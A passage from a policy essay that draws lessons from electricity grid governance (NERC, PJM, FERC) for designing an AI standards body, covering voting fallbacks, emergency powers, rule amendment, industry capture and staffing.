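The clearest lesson from electricity is that a stakeholder vote needs a fallback with a deadline. NERC's voters passed an inverter standard two months after the board invoked its special rule, whereas Europe postponed its high-risk AI rules when the supporting standards were late.

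Economic theory supports this. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe) models consensus standard-setting as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. A neutral party who can break the deadlock may improve the outcome even without knowing which proposal is better. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) finds that a self-regulator left alone may investigate its members too rarely, and that the threat of government oversight can largely correct this.

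PJM's 2011 capacity vote, however, illustrates how a fallback that predictably favors one side gives that side a reason to let the vote fail.

For AI, the fallback should therefore be something developers would rather avoid, such as a rule written by the agency itself, which FERC cannot do for reliability standards. The agency would also need enough technical staff for developers to believe it could write such a rule.

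### Emergency powers

In 2000, the head of California's grid operator secretly made a filing on price caps. This episode shows why an AI standards body should decide in advance who can act alone, for how long, and whom they must tell. New York's 120-day limit on emergency rules is a good model.

An AI standards body could also use alerts like NERC's to warn every developer about a newly discovered danger within days. In 2026 NERC issued an alert about data centers at its highest level and asked grid planners to respond by 3 August, months before binding standards could take effect, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. But NERC's alerts carry no penalties, and such an alert would not be enough if a model were already helping people attack computer systems.

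Stopping a model would probably require government action. The Cato Institute article cites a preliminary ruling that FINRA likely could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that suspended a company's main product would face the same objection. A safer design would let the body recommend a suspension and require the agency to decide within a day or two, with a full hearing afterward.

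### Who can change the body's own rules

The lesson that carries over best to AI is that the rules founders write can constrain an organization later. Blumsack describes PJM as "boxed in by its own governance structure". Its founding companies wrote the terms of that structure when joining was voluntary.

An AI body could easily start the same way. Thomas sees an advantage in a voluntary body, sponsored by the president before Congress acts, because its early members could set norms likely to last. PJM's experience makes that look more like a danger, since companies would have the most bargaining power at the start, when the government needed them to join.

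The rules on sectors, thresholds and board seats should therefore be set by statute, or in by-laws that the agency can amend. A voluntary body should have an expiry date, so that its members have to ask for renewal instead of defending terms they already hold.

Giving the agency that power carries the risk that politicians will take control of it, as they did with the grid boards in California and Texas. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House. Requiring public comment, written reasons and court review for each change would reduce the risk without giving members a veto.

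### Where the comparison is weakest

Suppliers and buyers at PJM have good reason to watch each other, but the companies that buy AI might not watch developers in the same way. Many want powerful models early and cheaply, and developers want to sell them. Much of the harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would fall on people who bought nothing. *The Political Complexity of Regional Electricity Policy Formation* (2018) found that a few "swing" voters push PJM's most contentious proposals toward passage or failure. In an AI body, the swing voters could be deployers and cloud companies that depend on the developers.

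Capture may therefore be a bigger risk for AI than deadlock, and it would be harder to see, because a weak rule that passes easily looks like consensus. But weak rules may not be in the companies' shared interest. Thomas reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee because competitors were moving ahead without one. A company in that position might welcome a strict rule that also bound its rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* adds that a disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did in the nuclear industry.

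The best test would be whether developers vote for costly rules that apply equally to all of them. Rules that burden some companies more than others could still produce PJM-style deadlock. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012) linked a slowdown in internet standards between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would gain from them. A rule on openly downloadable models, for example, would split AI companies similarly.

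The small number of developers gives each vote more weight too. In a sector of twelve, one vote moves the total by up to 0.083, about three times as much as in a sector of forty. Twelve companies can also agree on a position in a single call, which would be difficult for PJM's 500 voting members.

Engineers can reconstruct a blackout from measurements taken all over the grid, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, and expertise is increasingly concentrated in private companies. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that enforcing AI rules is fundamentally different from enforcing rules for earlier technologies with military uses because verification is difficult.

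*Beyond Training* (2026) rates ways of governing AI models while they are running and ranks industry self-regulation as the weakest of four scenarios. Three of the methods it examines cannot work under self-regulation because they need a trusted outside certifier. The paper does not consider industry bodies with accredited laboratories or independent auditors, which could do better. Its finding therefore supports using independent inspectors, whatever voting rule a standards body adopts.

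AI also lacks electricity's legal foundation. No AI statute has a test like the Federal Power Act's "just and reasonable" standard, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the September 2026 accord kept the United States on a self-regulatory path. Without a statute, an agency would have no legal standard for judging a vote's result, and companies could leave. Companies that agreed on release rules could also break antitrust law, which the law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats as the main limit on private governance.

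A law for AI could take years. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) recounts that the law for the grid came only after a blackout. NERC's standards have also improved largely in response to disasters, which is a poor plan for AI if some of its harms are irreversible. Grid failures can cause irreversible harm too, as when people died in the Texas storm, and a company can switch off an AI model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

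### Objections

Famous failures are a biased sample. PJM's members pass most of what comes before them, including some difficult reforms. Their overhaul of the process for connecting new power plants scored 4.37 in one senior committee and 4.52 in the other, according to Industrial News. The overhaul was more than a technical change because it altered which projects would move ahead first. Members may have agreed because a long backlog was hurting many of them.

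AI companies might reach similar agreement on reporting incidents or sharing information about attacks, which would benefit most of them. The failures in electricity are a better guide to rules that impose large costs on particular companies, such as a testing rule that can delay a product worth billions. The sample can't show how often such rules would fail at an AI body, but its designers should expect failures.

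Another objection is that government agencies are slow and companies lobby them too. FERC did take a long time to order winter standards, and industry bodies can speed up. *For the electric grid watchdog, the AI era is about moving fast* (Skibell 2026) quotes NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, as saying that NERC was working at "a record-setting pace". But NERC was working to a FERC deadline, and its project without one stalled. The relevant comparison is between an industry body backed by an agency and an industry body alone, and the electricity evidence favors having the agency. Lobbying is a reason to publish votes and drafts, since companies already influence AI policy out of public view, as Thomas points out.

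Experts might also leave if their employers had no binding vote. But companies take part in California's grid process and joined the work on Europe's code of practice without a vote in either, apparently because the rules will affect them. The threat to leave is more serious where membership is voluntary, as when Meta refused to sign the code. Compulsory membership would deal with that better than a veto would.

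The body would still need to hire people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making staff sell their shares, barring recent industry employees from boards and capping the proportion of staff from industry. Each rule would shrink an already small pool of candidates. A strict rule for board members and a looser one for technical staff would do the least harm, because staff would draft the tests but not decide whether to adopt them.
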